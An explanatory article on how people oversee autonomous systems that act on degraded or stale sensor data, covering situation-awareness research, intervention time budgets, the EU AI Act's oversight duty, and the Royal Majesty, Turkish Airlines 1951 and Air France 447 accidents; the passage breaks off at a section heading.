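# Human oversight of autonomous systems that act on degraded or stale observations

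## What overseeing a machine with poor or old information involves

Autonomous systems steer ships, land aircraft, drive cars, dose insulin and operate software. In most of these uses, a person must watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. That person is the overseer, whether aboard the machine or far away. Psychologists and engineers have studied this arrangement in aviation and process control since at least the 1970s. Much of their work concerns automation that breaks down or hands back control. Oversight is harder when the machine appears to work normally but is using measurements that are partial, wrong or out of date, and the overseer has to discover this in time to act.

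### The loop, and where its information goes bad

A sensor measures some part of the world. Software combines the measurement with earlier ones to estimate, for example, where a ship is, whether the lane ahead is clear, or whether a patient's glucose is falling. The system acts on the estimate, the action changes the world, and the sensor measures again. A display shows some of this information to the overseer, who can correct the machine, stop it or take it over. Any measurement or record on which the system bases an action counts as an observation, whether it is a radar echo or a saved web page that a software agent consults.

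A degraded observation is partial, noisy, obscured or wrong from the start, for instance because mud covers half the lens. A stale observation was right when the sensor took it, but the world has changed since. A new reading fixes staleness, but if the mud is still on the lens, the new reading will also be degraded, and its new time stamp will make it look current.

The overseer's information can also be bad, though not necessarily in the same way as the machine's. A driver looking through the windscreen can see a lorry that the car's camera misses, but a remote operator watching the camera's picture misses it too. The operator's picture may also be older than the machine's. The vehicle might react to a picture a tenth of a second old, while the same picture reaches the control room half a second later because of compression and the radio link. An overseer who has only the machine's data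 can check how the machine uses the data, but not the data itself.

Engineers measure staleness as the age of information. If t is the present time and u(t) is the time stamp of the newest observation that has arrived, then

age(t) = t − u(t).

The age of the latest observation grows until a newer one arrives, then drops, though never quite to zero, because the newer observation also took time to travel. How much a given age matters depends on how fast things move. A car moving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 15 m in half a second, or about three car lengths. For a ship at anchor, a depth reading half a second old is as useful as a current one.

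Software that tracks a moving object usually carries its last estimate forward and attaches an uncertainty to it, most often with the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Suppose a vehicle moves along a straight track at a speed that the software treats as known, so only its position must be estimated. The filter stores that estimate and a variance, the average squared error to expect. The variance is 1 m² just after a good position fix, and the designer adds 0.5 m² for every second without one to cover wheel slip, gusts and other small disturbances. After 30 seconds the variance is 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 16 m², and its square root, the standard deviation, is 4 m.

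When a new fix arrives, the filter combines it with the current estimate, giving the fix a weight of K = P / (P + R), where P is the filter's variance for its estimate and R is the sensor's variance. With P at 16 m² and R at 4 m², K is 0.8, so the estimate moves four fifths of the way towards the new fix and its variance falls to (1 − 0.8) × 16 = 3.2 m².

A weakness of this filter is that its variance depends only on the designer's two assumptions (how fast uncertainty grows and how noisy the sensor is) and on when the fixes arrive, not on what the fixes contain. With one fix a second, the standard deviation settles at about 1.1 m, even when the sensor has failed in a way that the designer did not foresee. If the sensor's reported position starts to drift along the track by 10 cm a second, the estimate drifts with it. After ten minutes the estimate is 60 m off, but the stated standard deviation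 is still 1.1 m.

Designers build in a check that compares each fix with the predicted position and rejects any fix that is too far away. This check would catch a sudden jump of 60 m, but it misses the slide because each fix shifts by only about 34 cm relative to the prediction, well within the ordinary scatter of about 2.4 m. A test on the average mismatch over several minutes would detect the slide, if the designers had included one. The filter can also underestimate its error during gaps between fixes. If the true speed is 0.5 m/s higher than the assumed speed, 30 seconds without a fix produce an error of 15 m, while the filter's estimate is 4 m. Confidence displays, which show the system's estimate of its own reliability, and predictive displays, which show where the machine should be by now, have the same limit.

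### What the overseer has to know, and how researchers measure it

Catching a fault like the slow slide requires situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988 at three levels: perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) gives a sample question for each level, drawn from a simulated flight task with fuel tanks and pumps. The questions are whether a given pump is switched on, whether the level in the tank is rising or falling, and whether the tank will fall below its lower limit within the next 30 seconds. Answering the second question requires knowing the state of every pump connected to the tank, and answering the third requires the answer to the second.

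Stale data can cause an overseer to make mistakes at any of the levels. Someone watching a drone may fail to notice that the altitude figure has not changed for 40 seconds. Another person may notice but think the drone is flying level. A third may work out that the figure has frozen while the drone descends, but still misjudge how soon it will reach the trees.

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is the freeze probe. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers can be checked against the simulator's data. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, 31 people each flew a 24-minute session that stopped twelve times, after stretches of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, for 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91. The method measures what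 people know rather than what they think they know. However, it cannot be used in real flight, it covers only what the experimenter thought to ask, and guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average. If the display shows a wrong figure, a person who repeats it has read the display correctly but is wrong about the world, so the score depends on which of the two the experimenter counts as the truth.

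Smith and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't require interrupting participants, so they tried to predict the probe scores from sensor readings of brain activity, eye movements, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance. On data kept out of the fitting, the models accounted for 14% of the variation in perception, 26% in projection, 36% in the total score and none in comprehension. A system that can use these sensors to detect whether its overseer understands the situation is therefore still some way off.

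Self-ratings are easier to collect than SAGAT scores. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten items after a trial, grouped into the demands of the situation, the supply of attention they had for it, and their understanding of it. The total is understanding plus supply minus demand. But people cannot rate what they did not notice. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART was more closely related to their confidence. An overseer may therefore score well on SART while watching a display that has frozen but still looks orderly.

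Wang and colleagues nevertheless used SART, because their trials were too short to freeze. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated car or drone but did not steer it. The vehicle drove or flew itself for about ten seconds, and then up to three others closed in on it at 15 m/s from roughly 50 m away. These could come from eight positions on one plane in the ground scenario, and from 14 positions at three heights in the air scenario. Participants relied on camera views, a vest with 40 small vibrating motors that indicated the direction of each hazard, or both. The screens were dark in the vest-only condition. Everyone did every combination three times and rated their awareness and workload after each trial.

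| Interface | Awareness, ground | Awareness, air | Workload, ground | Workload, air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.28 | 15.98 | 4.74 | 5.44 |
| Vest only | 23.69 | 21.52 | 4.64 | 5.53 |
| Cameras and vest | 25.45 | 21.52 | 4.81 | 5.79 |

People rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when monitoring the drone. The vest raised awareness, with or without the cameras, but the choice of interface made no reliable difference to workload. Only the vest and cameras together raised ratings of understanding reliably above those for cameras alone.

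These numbers are encouraging for designers of such vests, but in the air, people who could see nothing rated their awareness more than five points higher than people with four camera views. The vest may really be that good, or simple cues may feel like knowledge. Participants also reported aloud how many hazards had appeared, where, and in what order. The accuracy of those reports could have settled the matter, but the analysis leaves it out and relies on the ratings. Participants could also take as long as they liked to answer, although a drone 50 m away and approaching at 15 m/s arrives in 3.3 seconds. The simulation triggered the vibrations directly, so the vest never made the errors that a muddy sensor would cause.

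### Watching instead of doing

People who watch a machine do a job know less about the job than people who do it themselves, and they are slower to take over. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four parts of the problem: people's attention flags over long periods of monitoring, they come to trust a reliable computer more than they should, they lose awareness of the system's state, and their manual skills decay without practice.

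In an early experiment, an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, took over a navigation task and then failed. People took longer to reach a decision after the failure when their situation awareness had been low. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked.

That finding suggests that a middle course might work best. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out) between a person and a computer, with each function given to one or both. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at its centre, with more boxes on the screen than anyone could clear. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, control returned to the student three times, for a minute each time. In the other two,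 the simulation froze for questions that tested the student's awareness of the situation. Students cleared the most boxes when they planned and the computer helped to carry out the plan. They did worse when they and the computer generated the options together.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, also with 30 subjects, found that taking people out of the carrying-out stage hurt their recovery when the automation failed. This was also the stage where automation helped routine work most.

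In results pooled from 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, more automation tended to go with better routine performance but with worse situation awareness and worse performance after people had to take the task back. "More" automation here means a higher level of support or automation of a later stage of the work, where the stages run from gathering information through analysing it and choosing an action to carrying the action out. The pooled measure is a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with a higher score and −1 if it always went with a lower one. It was +0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after taking the task back (nine) and −0.29 for situation awareness (eleven). Reported workload fell slightly with more automation, but the result just missed statistical significance.

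The damage was greatest when automation went from only analysing information to also choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two levels, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, while the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured recovery, so the second figure rests on very few studies. It is still a concern for oversight, because a system that acts by itself already chooses its own actions.

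Researchers dispute how far this applies to real control rooms. Most of the 18 experiments used students on simplified tasks, and the pooling counted only whether differences were significant, not how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in process control, write that across twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models have shown "little utility in predicting performance outcomes". The work they cite for this was still in preparation, which weakens their claim but doesn't refute it. Findings on cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies find that partial automation leaves drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. The direction of the effect seems reasonably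 secure, but −0.34 is not a reliable forecast for a particular ship's bridge.

These experiments differ in a second way from overseeing a machine with bad data. When Kaber and Endsley's students had to take over, control passed to them, so they could easily tell. A system working from a drifting sensor keeps control and continues to produce output in the usual format, so the overseer must decide on their own to doubt it.

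People are not good at overseeing a machine that has poor or old information. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system, or leave it unchecked, when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers separate errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person does nothing because no alarm has sounded. Bad data encourage both, because a wrong estimate produces wrong advice and an alarm that relies on the same estimate stays silent. An overseer who checks a second screen may find that it agrees with the first only because both use the same sensor.

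In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice at the task and has to do tiring monitoring work, but must still step in at rare and crucial moments. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before. Poor sensing adds to the problem because the conditions that blind the sensors, such as fog, glare or a lost signal, often obscure the overseer's own view too.

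### The time budget

Even an alert, sceptical and well-trained overseer needs time. The time budget is the time between the onset of a problem and the last moment at which intervention still works, and a whole sequence has to fit into it:

T(detect) + T(alert) + T(orient) + T(decide) + T(act) + T(transmit) < T(available).

First, someone or something must detect that the observations are degraded or stale. The alert must then reach the overseer, who has to work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. For a remote overseer, transmission affects both the incoming picture and the outgoing command.

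A remote overseer may have only a few seconds to respond, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. A car is travelling at 30 m/s when low sun blinds its camera 200 m from a stationary lorry. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 m, so it must start within 125 m, which the car covers in 4.2 seconds. Detecting the blinded camera takes 1 second and raising the alert takes 0.5. The overseer then needs 2 seconds to orient, 1 to decide and 0.5 to act, and the link adds 0.3. The total is 5.3 seconds, so the car brakes too late and hits the lorry. At 20 m/s, braking takes only 33 m and the time available doubles to 8.3 seconds, so the same overseer can respond with 3 seconds to spare. Slowing down when sensing gets worse gives the overseer more time, and it is often easier than making the overseer faster.

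Some parts of the response time are harder to shorten than others. The out-of-the-loop problem lengthens orientation. In a driving simulator, people whose car had been steering itself and holding 40 mph responded to critical events much later than people who had been driving, apparently because they waited for the alarm. Detection is worse, since it has no upper limit. If the system cannot recognise that its sensing has degraded, detection takes until the overseer happens to notice, which can use up the available time before a human gets involved. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software registered the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before the impact, which was too late for a person to take in the situation and respond.

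In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation in software agents weaken the operator's mental model, leave less time to intervene and make supervision more work. When agents pass work to other agents, operations speed up and the consequences of a failure arrive sooner. They write that oversight cannot be assumed from "the mere presence of an operator". They do not measure these effects, and they leave the testing of supervision to later research with human subjects.

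The European Union has made some of this a legal duty. Article 14 of its Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. The article sets no time budget and no limit on the age of data. It applies directly to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic and electricity supply, and to AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. Cars, aircraft and marine equipment stay under their own safety laws, and the Act only obliges the EU to take requirements like Article 14 into account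 when it writes new rules under those laws. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but a 2026 amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

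## A cruise ship steered for 34 hours on estimated positions

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers believed they were in the Boston shipping lane, about 17 nautical miles away. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The night was clear and the sea calm, and all the navigation equipment worked except for one cable.

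The cable between the ship's GPS antenna and its receiver came loose about 52 minutes after departure, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). It ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where people could trip over it, and someone had painted it at least twice. The investigators could not determine what had pulled it out.

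Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning. It took the last known position and added the distance the ship should have covered since then, using speed from the ship's log and heading from its gyrocompass. For example, an hour at 14.1 knots on a heading of 336° puts a ship 12.9 miles further north and 5.7 miles further west. The calculation leaves out sideways movement caused by wind and current.

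The wind blew from the east-northeast for most of the voyage. The NTSB estimated that it could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, or about 8 miles a day, and it also pushed on the ship's tall sides. The NTSB report describes more than 34 hours of errant navigation, about the length of the whole voyage, but the times it lists show that the signal first failed at 12:52, about 33.5 hours before the grounding. A drift of 17 miles in 33.5 hours averages 0.51 knots. At the ship's average speed of 18.8 knots, that is equivalent to steering 1.5 degrees off course. The error grew by only about two miles during each officer's four-hour watch.

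### Why the warnings did not reach anyone

When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it gave a series of chirps lasting one second. It also showed the letters SOL, meaning it had no satellite solution, and DR, for dead reckoning, on a screen 3 inches high and 3.5 inches wide. The letters stayed there for the rest of the voyage. The receiver also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but no alarm was connected.

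The watch officers all knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier voyages. They all testified that they had not seen them on this one, although they plotted the ship's position every hour using the latitude and longitude from the same small screen. The crew noticed the letters immediately after the grounding. Before then, the officers had apparently read only the coordinates.

The receiver also changed a validity flag in the data it sent to the autopilot, but the autopilot did not read that flag. Raytheon had built the receiver and STN Atlas the autopilot, and their engineers had different interpretations of an industry standard for messages between marine instruments. The standard's message for reporting a receiver's mode had no code for dead reckoning, so Raytheon's receiver kept identifying itself as a GPS source and used the flag to mark its positions as invalid. The standard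 had another message type for dead-reckoned positions, but the receiver didn't use it.

STN Atlas's engineers expected anything labelled GPS to come from satellites. They assumed a receiver without a satellite position would leave the position blank, stop transmitting, repeat the same coordinates or send a special status message, and they designed the autopilot to react to those signs. Raytheon's receiver instead kept sending new, plausible positions. STN Atlas said it had been told during the ship's construction to expect a backup from Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used transmitters on land. It had not been told that the receiver would switch to dead reckoning.

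An automatic logger on the rear wall of the bridge printed a record of the fault. It took its course and speed from the GPS receiver, and from 13:11 on the first day it recorded a speed of 12.7 knots and a course that alternated between 197° and 000°, although the ship was heading about 336°. The investigators later used this record to work out when the signal had failed.

### An alarm that compared two copies of one estimate

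The autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning, compared it with the receiver's position, and sounded a loud alarm if the two differed by more than 200 m. Half a knot of drift covers 200 m in 13 minutes, so a comparison with the ship's true position would have exposed the error well before the first evening. But after the cable came loose, both positions were based on the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal.

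The officers had reason to trust this alarm. On earlier voyages, buildings or the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked satellite signals from reaching the antenna. When this happened, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the alarm usually sounded, which the crew called "chopping". The cruise line had moved the antenna four months before the accident to reduce it. The crew had therefore learned to expect obvious signs of GPS trouble, but this time they heard no alarm. The NTSB compared their reliance on the alarm to what the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry called a primary/backup inversion, in which people stop checking the main indicator, here the letters on the receiver, and wait for the backup alarm instead.

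Most of the other checks on the bridge also depended on the GPS receiver. The officers plotted its coordinates on the paper chart, and the radar screen used the same data to place the ship on its electronic map. The master visited the bridge several times and looked at both. Because both relied on the same receiver, their agreement was not evidence that the position was correct.

Loran-C was independent of GPS and showed the correct position when the ship grounded, but the autopilot accepted only one position source at a time and could not compare the two. The automatic throttle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed in 2009, also followed one faulty instrument while a second one worked. The chief officer testified that he had compared GPS and Loran-C by hand at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day, and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard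 to believe, because at a drift of half a knot the gap should have been about 14 miles by then, with the Loran-C position to the west. The NTSB found no evidence of a Loran-C fault and concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

### Buoys, lights and shallow water

At about 18:45 on the second day, the chief officer saw a radar target about 7 miles away. It appeared when and where he expected the BA buoy, which marks the entrance to the Boston shipping lane. He couldn't see it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the BA buoy. The target was probably the AR buoy, which marks a wreck 15 miles to the west-southwest. The wind had pushed the ship almost at right angles to its course, so it was still roughly on schedule when it passed the wrong buoy. A 15-mile error at that point also fits a steady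 drift of half a knot, which makes the chief officer's account of the Loran-C readings even less likely.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the lane cannot normally see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship and gave a position that matched the Royal Majesty's real one. The NTSB considered the second officer's failure to respond reasonable, because the call did not sound urgent and the position was about 17 miles from where he thought the ship was.

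The next buoy in the lane, BB, never appeared, but the second officer told the master that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had failed to show the buoy. He showed clear automation bias by using the display to explain away evidence that it was wrong. A lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, and the ship sailed through it. At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar at a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered the helmsman to turn hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

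The depth sounder also worked without GPS and had its own alarm. The officers normally set the alarm to sound when there was less than 3 m of water under the keel. After the accident, investigators found it set to 0 m, a setting the crew used in harbour to stop the alarm sounding continuously. At 3 m, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, whereas the master had less than five minutes after the ship veered.

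The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's inadequate training, poor design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the evening's clues. His false report about the buoy was serious because it denied the master a chance to investigate. But the master and all three watch officers had missed the letters on the receiver over a day and a half in good conditions, which is hard to attribute to one man's carelessness. STN Atlas had anticipated part of the problem in its manual, which warned of a point where "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

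### How to show that a position is no longer measured

Blanking the position when a receiver loses the satellites would prevent anyone from mistaking an estimate for a measurement, but it would also discard useful information. The error in the Royal Majesty's estimated position grew at half a knot. After ten minutes the estimate was only about 150 m off, not much more than the GPS's normal error of about 100 m. After a day it was 12 miles off, and the display still showed the same letters, DR.

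A better display would keep the estimate but show how long ago the last satellite fix was, and draw a circle around the estimated position that widens over time. If the designer had allowed one knot for wind and current, the circle would have had a radius of about 30 miles when the chief officer saw the buoy on his radar. Both the AR buoy and the BA buoy would have been inside it, giving him a reason to check which one he was seeing. Like the Kalman filter's stated error, though, the circle depends on the designer's assumptions, and a strong current could carry the ship outside it.

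The age of a position has to be counted from the last measurement, because the age of the last message can be misleading. The Royal Majesty's receiver kept sending new positions, so a counter that restarted with each message would have stayed near zero for the whole voyage. Every device that uses the position would also have to receive the time and source of the last satellite fix. On this ship, the warning letters appeared only on the receiver's small screen, while the position went on to the autopilot, the radar map and the paper chart. When the autopilot detected that it had lost its position source, it switched to its own estimate and highlighted this on every radar and navigation display, but on this voyage it never detected the loss.

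### Jamming and spoofing

A ship can now lose its satellite position even when every cable is intact. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals with radio noise, which usually leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a wrong position. A validity flag can still work when the position is missing, if other equipment reads it. But a spoofed receiver may mark the false position as valid, and a display of data age would show it as recent.

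On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward attributed the grounding to suspected GPS jamming, an inference from jumps in the position the ship broadcast. Establishing the cause would also require knowing what the officers saw on their displays and what else they checked.

A sudden jump is relatively easy for software to catch. An autopilot like the Royal Majesty's sounds an alarm if the satellite position is more than 200 m from the position it has calculated by dead reckoning. But it restarts that calculation from each satellite position it accepts, so a spoofer who shifted the position at half a knot, or about 15 m a minute, could stay under the limit indefinitely. The autopilot would steer the ship off its route to correct an error that did not exist. Letting the calculation run for longer before restarting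 it would reveal the gap, but dead reckoning alone cannot distinguish spoofing from a half-knot current.

To tell them apart, the crew need a known reference point outside the ship. The NTSB recommended that the cruise line's officers verify positions with landmarks, depth soundings and navigational aids, and use more than one source. This also helps against spoofing, because radar ranges to the coast, visual bearings and depths do not depend on satellites. Loran-C would help too, but the United States shut down its transmitters in 2010.

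### Supervising a ship from shore

An officer in a remote operations centre can miss even more than the Royal Majesty's officers did, because the red lights and the pale water are visible from shore only if cameras and sensors pick them up. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes two ways of supervising a ship remotely. The operator either evaluates the incoming navigation data and decides whether to take control, or stands by until the system asks for help. The second would have been useless on the Royal Majesty, because its autopilot detected nothing wrong.

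Even when the system alerts the operator, the operator needs time to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises research suggesting that taking over a highly automated inland vessel can require more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. For conventional merchant ships, survey estimates are in minutes, partly because people may have to walk to the controls. In a controlled study, operators performed worse when supervising three vessels than one, and whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over.

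Christensen and colleagues tried to cover this gap with a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text. After an alert, the model analyses a camera image and either chooses a short, cautious manoeuvre from a set that software has already checked for open water or keeps the boat where it is. A person can override it immediately with a joystick. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds retained most of the understanding of slower ones, and the researchers also ran the whole sequence on the water. The approach could give operators time to understand the situation, but the camera image goes stale while the model processes it. A boat moving at 5 knots travels about 26 m in 10 seconds. The system also relies only on cameras, so fog or a dirty lens could affect both the model and the operator.

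The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for shipping safety, adopted a code for maritime autonomous surface ships in May 2026. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is not mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

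The code's text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), states that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for. If one system leaves those conditions but the ship as a whole can still operate within its limits, the ship is in a degraded state and may continue. If the ship exceeds its overall limits, it should enter a planned fallback state and be able to notify its crew and remote operators. The quality of the link to shore should be monitored, and if the link weakens or is lost, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary. Remote operators should know the state of the link and have enough information and "ample time" to take control, though the code does not specify a number of seconds.

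These provisions address several of the failures on the Royal Majesty. They call for the risk assessment to consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, and for safety measures to consist mainly of independent layers. A designer who followed this advice would have reason to question an alarm that shares its inputs with the receiver it checks. The code's chapters on alerts, navigation, connectivity and remote operation do not specifically require displays to show the age of data or to distinguish measured positions from estimated ones. Separate 2004 IMO standards for shipboard navigation displays do call for a clear mark on information of doubtful integrity. However, the mark can appear only if the system has detected a reason for doubt, and a gradual spoof is designed to avoid detection.

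## Two airliners whose automation lost a trustworthy measurement

The officers of the Royal Majesty had a day and a half to notice a false position, but an airline crew may have only a minute to notice a false height or speed. Two airliners crashed in 2009 after a sensor fault of this kind. The automation on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 kept using the false value, while the automation on an Air France Airbus A330 detected that its values disagreed and disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly.

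### One altimeter for the throttles, another for the autopilot

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, flying from Istanbul to Amsterdam with 135 people aboard, crashed in a field 1.5 km short of the runway on 25 February 2009. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by timing a radio signal's trip down and back. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter was faulty. It had given false readings since just after take-off, and on the approach it showed −8 feet. The manufacturer of the altimeter's computer suggested that the signal might have passed straight from one antenna to the other without reaching the ground, but the investigators could not establish a cause.

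The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter. That altimeter was correct. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control speed, took its height from the left altimeter. It would have switched to the right one only if the left had marked its reading as unusable, but the left altimeter marked its reading of −8 feet as valid. This arrangement came from an older 737 design that gave the captain's side priority. The pilots' manuals did not explain it, and a crew using the right autopilot could reasonably assume that a fault on the left did not affect them.

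Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally closes the throttles so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. It does this when the radio height is below 27 feet, the flaps are extended beyond 12.5 degrees, the autothrottle is controlling speed, and the aircraft is neither holding a selected altitude nor levelling off at one. Flight 1951 met the last remaining condition at about 2,000 feet, when the crew selected a descent at a fixed rate, and the throttles closed. The autopilot, which was using the correct height, kept flying the approach.

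Both pilots' main displays showed the change. A strip along the top lists the automation's current modes, and the autothrottle's entry changed from MCP SPD, meaning it was holding the speed selected on the control panel, to RETARD. The entry was accurate but didn't give the reason for the mode, and the pilots had to work out that nothing was now protecting their speed. The voice recording contains no sign that anyone noticed. Research from the 1990s had already found that pilots do not actively look at these mode displays.

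### A hundred seconds at idle

Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it was above the normal descent path and had to descend and slow down at the same time. Pilots expect idle thrust in that situation. The Dutch Safety Board calculated that about 100 seconds passed between leaving 2,000 feet and the stall warning, and that for the first 75 seconds the aircraft flew as the crew had commanded.

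The false height had other effects in different parts of the cockpit. The landing gear warning sounded five times because the system calculated that the aircraft was about to land with its wheels up. The crew tried to engage the second autopilot but could not. The steering bars disappeared from the captain's display, as they normally do below 50 feet, and an amber light came on when the crew prepared the speed brakes. The captain remarked on the radio altimeter after the first gear warnings, and the safety pilot, who was observing because the first officer was still in training, mentioned its failure again on the approach. The crew therefore knew that the sensor was faulty, but they had no way of knowing that the throttles depended on it.

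The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at 10:25:23, at about 750 feet, while the crew were still working through the landing checklist. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path. At 126 knots the box around the speed figure turned amber and flashed. At 10:25:47, at 460 feet and 107 knots, the control columns began to shake, a warning that the wings were close to stalling and losing much of their lift.

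About 15 seconds remained before the impact. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Someone disconnected it three seconds after the warning began, but another six seconds passed before the levers went fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, and the engines needed almost four more seconds to reach full thrust. An immediate and correct response to the shaking would have saved the aircraft, but the pilots had only a few seconds to abandon their whole understanding of the approach and respond.

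The airline's rules required the approach to be stable at 1,000 feet. The Dutch Safety Board criticised the crew for continuing when it was not, and for failing to monitor the speed. It also criticised Boeing. In 2004 the company had reviewed two cases in which the same fault closed the throttles, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet, and had concluded that pilots had enough warning to recover. The online encyclopaedia article *Turkish Airlines Flight 1951* cites a 2020 New York Times investigation, which claimed that the inquiry had left out or played down criticism of Boeing after pressure from the company and US officials.

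### Ice in the airspeed probes

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard, all of whom died. The emergency began at 2:10:05 the next morning, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, according to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. The A330 measured its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that register the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals had probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could melt them. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

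The problem was known. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, work on fitting new probes began on 30 May, two days before the crash. European regulators had confirmed how severe the failure could be but had decided not to require the replacement.

A false speed also affects the measurements of altitude, temperature and wind, because the computers use speed to correct them. In the BEA's example of an A330 in similar conditions, ice reduces the calculated Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) from 0.8 to 0.3.

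| Quantity | True value | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The crew of flight 447 therefore had to deal with more than one wrong number. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and then the automatic thrust control disconnected too. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier, and the copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. A central screen listed the functions that had stopped working, but none of its first messages identified the cause, which was that the airspeeds disagreed. Even so, the other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but neither copilot began the procedure for unreliable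 airspeed.

Another display, the flight director, may have made things worse. It shows two crossed bars that indicate how the pilot should move the nose to follow the selected path. The bars disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and came back automatically whenever two of them matched again. By then the aircraft was climbing, and the flight director's mode had changed. From 2:10:26 the bars indicated a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and later one of 1,400, even while the stall warning was sounding. It is unknown whether the pilot was following the bars, but they would have led him towards the stall.

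### Why the change of control law mattered

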